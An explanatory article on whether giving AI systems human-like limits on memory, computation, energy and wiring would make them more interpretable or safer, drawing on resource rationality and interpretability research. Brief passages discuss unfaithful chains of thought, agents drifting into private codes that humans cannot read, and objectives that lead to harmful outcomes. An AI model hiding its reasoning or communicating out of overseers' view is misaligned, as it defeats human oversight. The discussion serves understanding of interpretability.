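# Human-likeness as a design constraint for AI interpretability and safety

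## What does it mean for an AI system to be human-like?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, human-likeness is a machine's similarity to people in a stated respect, such as its answers, the steps by which it reaches them, or the memory and time it has to work with. Cognitive scientists have long built human-like programs to study the mind. Some researchers now suggest that an AI system with a small working memory, slow responses or a small energy budget would be easier to understand, and perhaps safer, than a system without such limits. Human-likeness is then a design constraint, because the builder gives up part of what a computer could do in the hope of getting a more manageable system.

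Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on exactly what the machine and the person have in common. The word "human-like" is a poor guide to this because people use it both for a chatbot that apologises and for a laboratory model of how children learn to count.

### Four kinds of likeness

An AI system can be human-like in its *limits*, *internal process*, *representations* or *behaviour*, and being human-like in one of these ways does not guarantee being human-like in another. For example, a program that does arithmetic would have human-like limits if it could hold only three or four numbers at a time. Its internal process would be human-like if it worked out 47 × 6 by adding 240 and 42, and its representations would be human-like if it treated 47 as "nearly 50". Its behaviour would be human-like if it gave the answers people give, including the wrong ones, and took longest on the problems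 people find hard. A pocket calculator that can store only three numbers has a human-like limit but is not human-like in the other three ways.

Human-likeness in a model's representations is usually called representational alignment, the degree to which the model treats as similar the things that people consider similar. A model might label every photograph of a leopard correctly and still represent leopards as more similar to spotted sofas than to house cats. Its answers would reveal the problem only when someone tested it on a spotted sofa.

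Researchers usually distinguish kinds of human-likeness using the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes it uses, and the implementational level concerns its physical realisation in neurons or silicon. A machine can be human-like at any one of these levels and very different from humans at the others. Likeness in behaviour belongs roughly to the computational level, since it is about which outputs go with which inputs, while likeness in process and representations belongs to the algorithmic level. Human limits are harder to place because they have physical causes, such as a brain of fixed size, but also change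 the problem. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that a mind with one brain and one lifetime has to solve a special subset of the problems that a machine might face.

Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, is an example of likeness at only one level. It predicts human choices very well, but *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) calls it "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, even by different processes. Strong equivalence, a notion from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, also requires their processes to match. The paper defines that match by seven features of a process, so its test is stricter than comparing outputs but looser than requiring the same algorithm. The evidence against Centaur is that its predictions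 fail when small changes to a task's wording change what the task means to people but not how the model treats it.

That failure matters for other models too. If a model is human-like only in its behaviour, and has been tested only on a certain range of tasks, there is little reason to expect the likeness to hold outside that range. As Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis*, infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given set of observations, so an observer cannot infer the process from behaviour alone.

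Even behaviour alone is hard to define as human-like, because people differ from each other and one person plays the same game differently on different days. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a work on video-game agents, describes human-like behaviour as a set of regions that overlap and partly conflict. It proposes a negative definition, in which designers begin by ruling out what is clearly not human, for example a character that reacts faster than any eye and hand could. One practical advantage of limits is that a cap on reaction speed is much easier to specify than "plays like a person". However, an agent that stays within the cap can still do things that no person would think of doing.

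### Human-like, human-level and human-sounding

A human-level system performs a task as well as people do, whatever method it uses. Ying and colleagues distinguish this from human-like behaviour, which they take to include people's errors, their degrees of uncertainty and the spread of their answers, as well as the answers most people give. The distinction is conceptual; their study of how people answer existing AI tests concerns the shortcomings of those tests. A program that solves mathematical problems by methods foreign to human thought may be human-level without being human-like. Another may be unsure and make mistakes where people do, yet score worse than they do overall.

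Rubik's cube shows that a system can outperform people without solving a problem the way they do. Griffiths describes a computer solution that uses a gigantic lookup table of the shortest path from every position, none longer than 20 moves. Nobody could memorise the table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and work through intermediate goals such as completing one side, a method that could fit into a short booklet.

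Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, also hold that being human-like and being human-level are logically independent. But they call a system human-like if it thinks by processes comparable to those of humans, whereas Ying and colleagues define the term, for their purposes, by behaviour. Centaur would do fairly well by the behavioural definition and badly by the process-based one. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is human-like, unless they say each time which definition they are using.

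A human-sounding manner is a separate kind of human-likeness, and much easier to produce. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, list the design features that create it: personal pronouns, small talk, expressions of emotion, emoticons and a face. They distinguish these from anthropomorphism, people's tendency to see human qualities in things, which can occur without any such design (people see faces in car headlights). In late 2023 they held focus groups with 30 technology workers and found that the participants meant many things by "humanlike". One participant found a chatbot humanlike because it made common comma mistakes. One engineer found AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, humanlike because it defied expectations, although Griffiths reports that Go experts have found the play of such systems alien.

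A human-like manner can affect how much users trust a system, but it is not evidence about the memory, process or representations behind the words. For example, a language model that writes "let me think about that for a moment" may not be thinking slowly, or at all.

### Three human limits

Proposals to make AI human-like for the sake of safety are mostly about limits, so it helps to know what the human ones are. Griffiths names three:

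- **Time.** A person has one lifetime in which to learn, well under a million hours of experience. Often there is far less, since somebody who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive to see them.
- **Computation.** Each person has a single brain with a fixed capacity.
- **Communication.** Nobody can copy the contents of one brain directly into another. People have to talk, write, draw and teach.

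Ordinary AI systems are not bound by the human limit on learning time because their developers can supply more data. AlphaGo trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play before it beat one of the world's best Go players. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is small by later standards, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

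Computer scientists can overcome a machine's limit on computation by spending money. When a problem is too hard for the time available, they often add processors, which no one can do to a brain. Machines escape the limit on communication by direct copying. An engineer can transfer what one system has learned to another, or many copies can gather experience in parallel and pool it in a single system. According to Griffiths, language and teaching bring people closer to that kind of copying, but people never reach it.

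The three limits also make each other worse. Short lives magnify the effect of small brains, and poor communication makes it harder to draw on other people's thinking. Imposing only one of these limits on a machine may therefore achieve little. For example, a thousand copies of a slow system that share everything they learn are not under human limits in any useful sense.

Griffiths writes mainly to explain human intelligence. He expects machines to share its traits where they face the same constraints, but most machines don't face them. His example of one that does is a space probe, which has to act alone on little power, with a slow, low-bandwidth radio link to Earth. The safety proposals go further and would impose human limits on machines that have no practical need for them.

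A designer can impose a limit as either a cap or a penalty. For example, a system could have only four memory slots, or it could use any number of slots but lose points for each one. Theories of rational thought under limits use both.

### Bounded and resource rationality

Standard economic theory starts from an agent with no limits on thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this agent as knowing all its options, foreseeing their consequences and being able to solve any optimisation problem they pose. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage saw an absurdity in this, because a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit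 to obey the theory fully, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, proposed in 1955 to replace this figure with one whose choices fit the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. He later called the idea *bounded rationality*. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths illustrate it with a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

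Bounded rationality in this general form excludes very little. Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists have often invoked it without saying what the bounds are or how they affect performance. AI researchers had meanwhile developed stricter versions. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1980s paper that went online in 2013, Horvitz stressed weighing the expected benefits of further computation against its disadvantages, including those of acting on a half-finished result. Later work defined *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, but there isn't always one that is perfectly rational.

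*Resource rationality* applies the same idea to minds. It means making the best use of limited computation, with the cost of thinking counted against its benefit. Griffiths gives a compact formula for it, under the name of rational metareasoning (reasoning about how to reason):

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c}\Big[\,\max_{a}\, E_{p_c(x\mid a)}\big[u(x)\big] - \mathrm{cost}(c)\Big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

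- $c$ is a computation the system could carry out before acting, such as comparing two prices or simulating ten moves ahead; $c^{*}$ is the best one.
- $a$ is an action, and $x$ is an outcome of that action.
- $p_c(x\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ after action $a$, as computation $c$ estimates it. More thinking usually gives a better estimate.
- $u(x)$ is the utility of the outcome.
- $E$ is the expected value, here the average utility under those estimated probabilities. The inner "max" picks the action for which it is highest.
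- $\mathrm{cost}(c)$ is the price of the computation in time, effort or energy, in the same units as utility.

Under this theory, the best computation is the one that maximizes the expected utility of the action it leads to, minus the utility lost by running the computation. Unlike the classical theory, which ranks only actions, this one ranks ways of thinking, so it bears on a system's internal processes as well as its outputs.

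*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives the simplest concrete case. It scores a planning strategy by $R_{\text{total}} - \lambda N$, where $R_{\text{total}}$ is the expected total reward, $N$ is the number of planning operations, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each operation. Suppose a planner can find a route worth 50 points with 20 operations, or a route worth 45 points with 5. If the penalty is one point, the 5-operation plan scores higher, by 40 to 30. If the penalty is a tenth of a point, the 20-operation plan scores higher, by 48 to 44.5, even though the planner's goal is the same.

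Taken literally, Griffiths's formula would give a high score to a computation that ended in wishful thinking, because it values an action by the estimate that the computation itself produced. Lieder and Griffiths instead score a mental strategy by its expected results in the environment, minus the opportunity cost, since effort spent on one decision is unavailable for the next. They also consider only strategies that a brain could execute. They do not suppose that people solve such equations in their heads, since evolution, learning and development have mostly found the good shortcuts already. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, place this kind of analysis between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels because it starts from a problem and a set of limits and derives a process.

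Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to tell how closely people fit the theory of resource rationality. Perfect use of its resources is therefore not enough to make a machine human-like in process. Its basic operations and the resources they use would also have to resemble ours, and people would have to be reasonably resource-rational themselves.

The most important point for safety is that the utility function $u$ is an input that the theory doesn't supply. In Lieder and Griffiths's account of rational analysis, the method that theirs extends, the researcher first specifies the system's goals, and everything else follows from that choice. Horvitz took utility from the user. In a 1983 book quoted on Boris Smus's website, Simon called reason "wholly instrumental": it can find ways to reach a goal but can't choose the goal. A designer could put a minus sign in front of $u$, and the formula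 would then select an equally efficient way to bring about the worst outcomes.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, report that recent proposals on AI safety and alignment have taken up resource rationality. They say this is because an AI system has to suit people whose thinking is limited and whose preferences may be inconsistent. Here the limits belong to the person, and the system needs a good model of them. Building the limits into the system is a different idea and needs its own arguments.

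### Four properties that limits might improve

People who say that a human-like system would be "easier to understand" or "more trustworthy" may have several properties in mind. A system can have each one without the rest, as the invented examples in the table show. In the last row, a system's *objective* is what its choices in effect aim at, whether or not its designers intended it.

| Property | Meaning | A system with this property and none of the other three |
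|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How far people can work out why a system produced an output, including by examining its internals | A pump controller runs on one short chaotic equation. Engineers can trace any setting afterwards from the logs, but operators see no reasons, cannot foresee the next setting, and sometimes lose a pipe. |
| Legibility | How easily a person can follow a system's reasoning or intentions from what it shows | A medical chatbot writes out clear steps towards each dose. Nobody can find out why the network chose those steps, a second run gives different ones, and some of the doses would kill. |
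| Predictability | How accurately a person can say what a system will do next | A sealed heater with no display comes on at full power every midnight. Nobody knows why, and one night it will set fire to the curtains. |
| Safety | Not causing serious harm, including in unfamiliar situations and when the system's objective is wrong | A huge neural network plays chess on a computer with no outside connection. Nobody can explain, follow or foresee its moves, and the worst it can do is win. |

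The chess program is safe because of where it is used, and the same network could be dangerous if it controlled a power station. The medical chatbot is probably the most dangerous of the four, because its clear written reasoning can easily make people think they know what the network is doing.

The claims that human limits make AI systems easier to understand and safer both need testing. In support of the first, *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that people struggle to anticipate how current systems will fail because those systems learn and work under non-human conditions, with a superhuman memory for patterns in text and little grounding in action. The paper separates a system's capability from its distance from human constraints, so a very capable system could in principle still have constraints close to human ones. This argument still needs measurements to support it, and "easier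 to understand" could mean more interpretable, more legible or more predictable, each of which requires its own evidence. The safety claim has to hold even for a system with the wrong objective, because the formula for resource rationality does not exclude bad utility functions.

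## Why would human limits make a system easier to understand?

The argument is that human limits force people to think and communicate in ways others can usually follow, and that the same limits would force a machine to do so too. Someone who cannot calculate much has to break a problem into parts, and someone who cannot keep much in mind has to work with a few items at a time. People also have to put their thoughts into words, because they cannot copy them directly into another person's head.

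Most of the material for this argument comes from Griffiths, but the conclusion about readable machines is an inference from his examples. That conclusion is mainly about legibility, and it applies to interpretability only if the machine actually uses the parts, items and words that a person sees.

### How limits produce parts, rules and words

Limited computation favours subgoals because they make searching cheaper. Suppose a task takes six steps, with ten options at each step. A planner that compares every complete sequence has a million to get through. If it knows a good halfway point, it can plan the two halves separately, with a thousand sequences in each, or 2,000 altogether. In general, with $b$ options at each of $d$ steps, splitting the task into $k$ equal parts cuts the number of sequences from

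$$b^{d} \quad\text{to}\quad k\,b^{d/k}.$$

A machine with enough computing power can plan all the way to the end without subgoals, so Griffiths regards them as a consequence of limited computation and not as a necessary part of intelligence. But subgoals are very useful to a person watching. A subgoal such as reaching a halfway point gives the steps before it a purpose, and anyone can check whether those steps achieved it.

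Reusing old solutions also saves effort. In *Humans*, a talk on doing more with less, Griffiths (2019) says that engineers usually apply a single large neural network to a problem, whereas people assemble a solution from pieces of computation. Someone who has understood a piece once can recognise it when it appears again.

Working memory is a further limit, beyond Griffiths's three. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue that tight limits on working memory have led people to memorise intermediate steps instead of whole complicated routes, and to store information in compact codes. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player must move one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves,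 which hardly anyone could memorise individually. But one rule generates them all: move everything above the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the rest on top of it. The same rule works for three discs or thirty. Cohen and colleagues suggest that building AI systems under similar constraints could make them more interpretable.

Limited communication leads to language and teaching. Griffiths mentions a proposal that people build sentences out of reusable parts because they have little time to pass on what they know. A human Go player can draw on more than one lifetime of play because earlier players wrote down and discussed what they had learned. To do that, they had to find reasons for their moves that other people could understand. Machines that exchange data directly don't need to find such reasons.

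### The Rubik's cube and Go

The Rubik's cube is the clearest example because there are two good ways to solve it, and only one is easy to explain. The other uses a computer's lookup table, which gives a path of at most 20 moves from each of about 43 quintillion positions. If someone asks why the seventh move of one path turns the left face, the only answer is that the shortest path goes that way. The table has very little structure from which to build a better answer, and reading it at one entry a second would take more than a trillion years.

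The human method of solving a Rubik's Cube takes around 50 moves, but a solver can explain the reasons for them. For example, a turn of the left face might be part of a memorised sequence for moving one corner without spoiling a finished side. The method takes longer to carry out than the computer's solution, but a short booklet can describe it, and a reader cares mostly about the description.

Human limits were only part of what produced the booklet. People also had to look for the methods in it and teach them to others. Many people with ordinary limits try to solve a scrambled cube, fail and give up. A machine with a small memory and nobody to learn from might also be bad at the cube.

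Griffiths explains that Go experts sometimes found the play of AI systems alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves. A human player might place a stone to capture a group or defend a corner, whereas the program plays the move most likely to yield a small expected advantage many steps later. A commentator who asks what the move is for might learn that it raises the chance of winning from 54 to 55 per cent, which is an excellent reason to play it but doesn't explain much.

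Go also shows a gap in the argument. A limit on computation makes some shortcut necessary, but the shortcut doesn't have to be subgoals. No computer can search every possible game of Go to its end, so Go programs need a shortcut too. AlphaGo's was to use neural networks to judge which positions were promising, which left only a tiny fraction of the possibilities to search, but a person can't read that kind of shortcut.

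### Short codes can be private

Limits on memory have the same weakness. Suppose a system has to tell 1,000 objects apart using units that can only be on or off. Ten units are enough, because they have 1,024 combinations. In one code, the first unit might stand for living or non-living and the second for large or small. Another code might assign the combinations at random. Both use ten units, so the memory limit gives no reason to prefer the readable one. A system that also has to deal with new objects does better with a code that follows real regularities, but people may not have words for them. A penalty on energy use likewise favours codes that use little energy, whether or not people can read them.

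In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat explanation as a special kind of compression, one that must help somebody understand the thing being explained. An equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings, and whoever has the equation understands the pendulum better. A zip file is also compressed, but they point out that it doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

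Agents that have to communicate can also develop a private code. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which software agents learned to communicate to do a task together. Kottur and colleagues found that such agents could achieve near-perfect results with a protocol that people could hardly interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that already communicated in human language and rewarded them only for doing the task. The agents' language drifted away from human language unless the researchers constrained its grammar and meaning. When communication is limited, it is more efficient to send only what the other agent needs. Such a limit favors a language shared with whoever the machine has to communicate with, which may be another machine rather than a person.

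A machine that uses human words may not mean the same thing by them as people do. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested this with the word "red" on three models that handle both images and text. They made increasingly red copies of a picture of a handwritten digit and tested which copy in each pair the models treated as redder. The models disagreed with each other in most cases and often got the order wrong. Two of them could change their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. The researchers then set aside the answers of Moondream2, the model with the most errors, and matched its internal representation of each picture to those of sample pictures they had sorted by redness. This gave exactly the right order, which showed that the model had information about redness that its answers didn't convey.

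### Errors and costs

Saving effort also leads to systematic mistakes. Griffiths explains in his talk why people worry too much about sharks. Someone deciding whether to go snorkelling cannot work through every possible outcome, so they imagine a few. If outcomes came to mind as often as they really happen, a rare disaster would almost never be among them. Even in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, a player would have to imagine 38 random outcomes to be 99.9 per cent sure of thinking of the bullet. (Griffiths says about 51, which is the figure for 99.99 per cent.) When there is time for only a few samples, it is better to imagine each outcome $x$ with a probability proportional to

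$$p(x)\,|u(x)|,$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of the outcome and $|u(x)|$ is the size of its utility, good or bad. Suppose a pleasant swim is worth one point, while a shark attack costs a million points and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The attack would then come to mind about half the time. The method gives steadier decisions from a few samples, at the price of greatly overestimating the danger from sharks.

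Limited foresight can produce the opposite mistake. Griffiths gives the example of someone who can plan only five years into a twenty-year career and does better by overestimating the chance of good events. A machine that saved effort in these ways would give reasons that people recognised at once, but those reasons would be biased, and readers who take the same shortcuts would find the bias hard to notice.

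Imposing human limits on a machine that doesn't have them also has a drawback. Griffiths explains that most machines don't face the full set of human limits because they don't have to combine autonomy, real-time operation and the ability to do many kinds of task. Each of those is hard to engineer, and a designer can usually get a particular job done without them. Getting more data is also often easier and more successful than building good assumptions into a learning system, a finding that AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". Capping a system's data and computing power therefore means giving up what has worked best. A few systems face such limits anyway. Software that adapts to its user, for instance, may have to learn from a handful of examples, since a new user may abandon it if it learns slowly.

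### Whose limits matter?

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that an explanation has to fit its reader's limits, but the system it explains doesn't have to share them. A program that alphabetizes ten million names does far more than a person could, yet one sentence explains it. A computer with unlimited memory can still solve a Rubik's cube by the method in the instruction booklet.

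Barbiero and colleagues build their theory of interpretability around the reader. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of deciding how far each concept applies to a thing, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions:

- **Shared meanings.** The model agrees with the user about what each concept means. If the user thinks one object is rounder than another, so must the model.
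- **No hidden influences.** The output depends only on the shared concepts. If the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should not change the answer.
- **Manageable combinations.** The model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can reason about.

The last condition excludes a rule made of a thousand clauses joined by "and". Such a rule can be well defined, and every clause may be familiar, but nobody could hold the whole rule in mind. None of the three conditions concerns the model's speed, its energy supply or the amount of data it learned from, so a supercomputer could meet all three.

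The scope of the objection depends on whether people could in principle understand a machine that does not share their limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that they could *explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, including neural networks. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people have limited memory, speed and attention, but the strong form assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. They don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the class of systems to be defined later. They claim that research into the internal workings of neural networks cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

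If explanatory optimism is true, people can in principle understand a machine without giving it human limits, but understanding it may take longer than they have to decide whether to trust it. If explanatory optimism is false, some machines use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what the machine does but nobody can translate into human terms. The case for human limits would then be stronger, provided the limits kept such concepts out.

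Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models might contain non-human concepts. Part of their case is a counting argument. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be more possible groups of states than finite descriptions. Real networks have a finite number of states, but even 100 states can form $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different groups. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these groups are arbitrary and play no part in what a network does, so the argument shows only that there is room for non-human concepts.

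If most of the concepts that researchers find in models are familiar, that may be because researchers looked for familiar ones. To find out how a model represents refusal or deception, they usually start with examples that people have labelled as refusal or deception. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers commonly judge it by whether people can name what it finds.

Pierucci and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "overturned expectations", but the model could be using a more exact relation that has no name. Researchers could look for such cases by finding a structure that recurs across many inputs, changing it, and checking whether the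 model's behaviour changes consistently. If every attempt to name the structure failed, it would be a candidate for a non-human concept.

Pierucci and colleagues leave it to experiment to determine whether trained models contain non-human concepts. They also expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from what people have written. It would also be hard to tell a concept that people cannot grasp from one that nobody has worked out yet. But if non-human concepts do exist, a cap on memory would not necessarily remove them. The system would have fewer concepts, but it would keep those most useful to it, which might not be the ones most familiar to us.

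### Explanations added afterwards

Defenders of human limits can reply that an explanation suited to the reader may still not match what the system did. A program could look up its Rubik's cube moves in the giant table, then have a second program make up a reason for each one. The reasons might be short, clear and written for a beginner, but they wouldn't describe how the first program chose its moves. A system that worked through subgoals would have real ones to report.

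Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a difference between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model, layer by layer. An explanation that is only behaviourally faithful may be good enough for cases like those already tested, but in an unfamiliar case its outputs can differ from the model's, and there may be no warning. Chains of thought can have this problem. When Barbiero and colleagues tested the language model Qwen2.5, its predictions were largely independent of the reasoning it wrote out, at least by a measure based on small changes to its internal state.

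This is a good reply to anyone who would be content with explanations added afterwards. But it is really an argument for making the explanation part of the process, and a designer can do that without copying human limits on time, data or energy. Barbiero and colleagues do it by making a model's output pass through a set of named concepts. This too has a cost, which they express as

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z).$$

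Here $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ measures how much information one variable contains about another. $Z$ is the input as the model represents it, $C$ is the set of readable concepts computed from $Z$, and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction that a readable rule makes from those concepts. The concepts may contain less information about the answer than $Z$ does, but never more. A simple rule may also fail to use all the information in the concepts.

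A small language model trained on simple stories predicted the next word from 623 concepts alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a second channel for whatever the concepts left out closed most of the gap. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. That seems too optimistic. In their preferred design, an engineer can switch the second channel off and recover the readable model intact, which is a real advantage. But while the channel is on, it supplies the part of the prediction that the concepts can't account for.

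Their tests of Steerling-8B, a much larger language model built around concepts, show that such models still depend on far more concepts than a person can keep track of. The model has about 33,000 concepts that its developers specified. When the researchers set aside its other, unlabelled concepts, its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the 33,000. When they then allowed only the 16 most active concepts to count, the predictions depended on exactly those 16 but got worse. A cap of 16 is close to a human limit and makes the model easier to follow, but it restricts how many concepts a prediction can draw on. It doesn't limit the model's speed or energy use.

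## Do networks that pay for energy and wiring become easier to read?

A cap on the number of concepts in a prediction is meant to help the reader, but brains also have physical limits. A neuron uses energy when it fires, and a long fibre between two neurons takes up space and delays the signal. As Akarca recounts in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Ramón y Cajal proposed over a century ago that nervous systems save material, space and time. Several research groups have imposed similar limits on artificial neural networks, and some of the resulting networks have parts that a person can identify. It is less clear that this is because the networks resemble brains.

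### How a cost enters training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activity, which is the number it passes on, and each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong the network's answers are. To make the network pay for something, a designer adds it to the score:

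$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{cost}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty on energy and wiring counts relative to the task loss. Suppose that removing a connection would raise the task loss by 0.02 and lower the penalty by 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the weighted penalty falls by only 0.005, so the connection stays. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the weighted penalty falls by 0.05, so training removes the connection. If $\lambda$ is very large, training produces a network that does almost nothing.

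Researchers have tried three main kinds of penalty. In the table, $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them in an imagined space.

| What the network pays for | Cost | What training then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, as a stand-in for energy | $\sum a_i^2$ | Quiet units. One unit at 2 costs more than two units at 1, so strong activity is especially expensive. |
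| Number of connections | Count of non-zero weights | A few connections that each do a lot |
| Connection length | $\sum d_{ij}\lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | Short or weak connections, with units that work together placed close to each other |

The number of nonzero weights is awkward to train on because it doesn't change until a weight reaches exactly zero. Designers therefore often penalize the total size of the weights, $\sum \lvert w_{ij}\rvert$, or cap the number of nonzero weights.

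If only activity is penalized, training can lower the penalty without changing the network's outputs by shrinking every unit's activity and enlarging the weights applied to it. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) therefore penalize both activity and weights in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*.

### Why an energy cost can give each unit one job

Whittington and colleagues asked when a single unit represents one factor, such as an object's size, and when it mixes several. A unit that mixes size with brightness is hard to read, since the same activity could mean a large dim object or a small bright one. Their explanation combines the energy cost with the fact that a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative.

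Suppose size and brightness vary independently between −1 and 1. A unit that tracks only size needs a constant baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A unit that tracks 0.8 × size − 0.6 × brightness needs a baseline of 1.4, because that combination can fall to −1.4. The baseline uses energy all the time. If all values are equally likely, two such mixed units use an average energy of about 4.6, while two single-factor units carry the same information using about 2.7.

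For any number of units and factors, the lowest average energy is

$$E\lVert z\rVert^2 = \Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C + a^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq l}\lvert M_{jk}\rvert\lvert M_{jl}\rvert .$$

Here $z$ is the list of activities, $a$ is the largest value a factor can take, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each factor. $M_{jk}$ is how strongly unit $j$ responds to factor $k$. $C$ is the total variance of the activities, which the theory fixes so that the network can't save energy by shutting off its units. Only the last term depends on mixing, and it is zero only if no unit responds to more than one factor.

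The proof covers only units whose activity is a linear function of the factors. The published version of a related theorem omitted that condition, and a corrected version gives a counterexample to the original claim, in which units work in pairs. One unit fires when size and brightness add up to more than zero, and its partner fires when they add up to less, so neither needs a baseline. This arrangement uses half the energy of the best linear one, and every unit in it mixes the two factors. Pairs that each handled one factor would be easier to read but use exactly the same energy, so penalizing energy use does not steer training toward them.

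The evidence for nonlinear networks therefore comes from experiments, which were mostly encouraging. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on scrambled mixtures of six independent factors and scored each unit by how far its activity reflected one factor more than the rest. In a network with one hidden layer of 188 units, the factors separated only when all the constraints were in place. A network with five such layers also separated them, but when the researchers distorted the data, the factors stayed mixed in the early layers and separated only in the later ones. The researchers also trained a larger model, with about 766,000 parameters, on pictures of coloured shapes. It did as well as methods built to separate factors, and often better.

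The factors also have to be independent in the data. In a simulation of rodents navigating, separate groups of units represented places and objects when the objects' positions changed from one environment to the next. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the units mixed the two. Many real factors are correlated (large animals tend to be heavy), so a network trained on ordinary data would probably have fewer units that each represent a single factor than these experiments suggest.

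### What a charge for wiring does

Units in an ordinary network have no location. An engineer could shuffle the units in a layer, along with their connections, and the network would work exactly as before, so related units have no reason to be near each other. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each unit a position and charged for the length of its connections. Leaving out a small charge for each unit's built-in offset, their training loss is

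$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum d_{ij}\lvert w_{ij}\rvert, \qquad d_{ij} = A\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert + y_{*},$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the task loss, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the units' positions along their layers, and $y_{*}$ is the gap between layers. The setting $A$ controls how much sideways distance matters. Every so often, the method also swaps two units in the same layer if that shortens the wiring.

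The results are easy to see in drawings of the networks. A network trained on two formulas with no inputs in common split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another learned to classify points on two interlocking crescents with only six useful hidden units. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the performance loss as modest at worst, although the error on one of the formulas rose elevenfold, from a very low level.

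Seeing a network's structure clearly doesn't fully explain how it works. A network that learned addition on a clock with 59 hours developed three visible modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but three reliable voters would still get the right answer after losing one, so the modules must depend on each other more than that comparison suggests. The structure also varied between training runs. Changing the starting weights by about one part in a million was enough to alter the later layers, so someone who understood one network would have to start partly afresh with the next.

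Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues applied a similar penalty to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in and so can remember earlier inputs. They wanted to understand brains, and MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes their system as a very simplified model of a brain. The penalty on a connection depended on its length and its role in communication across the whole network. As the networks learned a task that required inference, they became modular, with units of similar function close together and only a few steps between any two units. Primate brains commonly have the same features.

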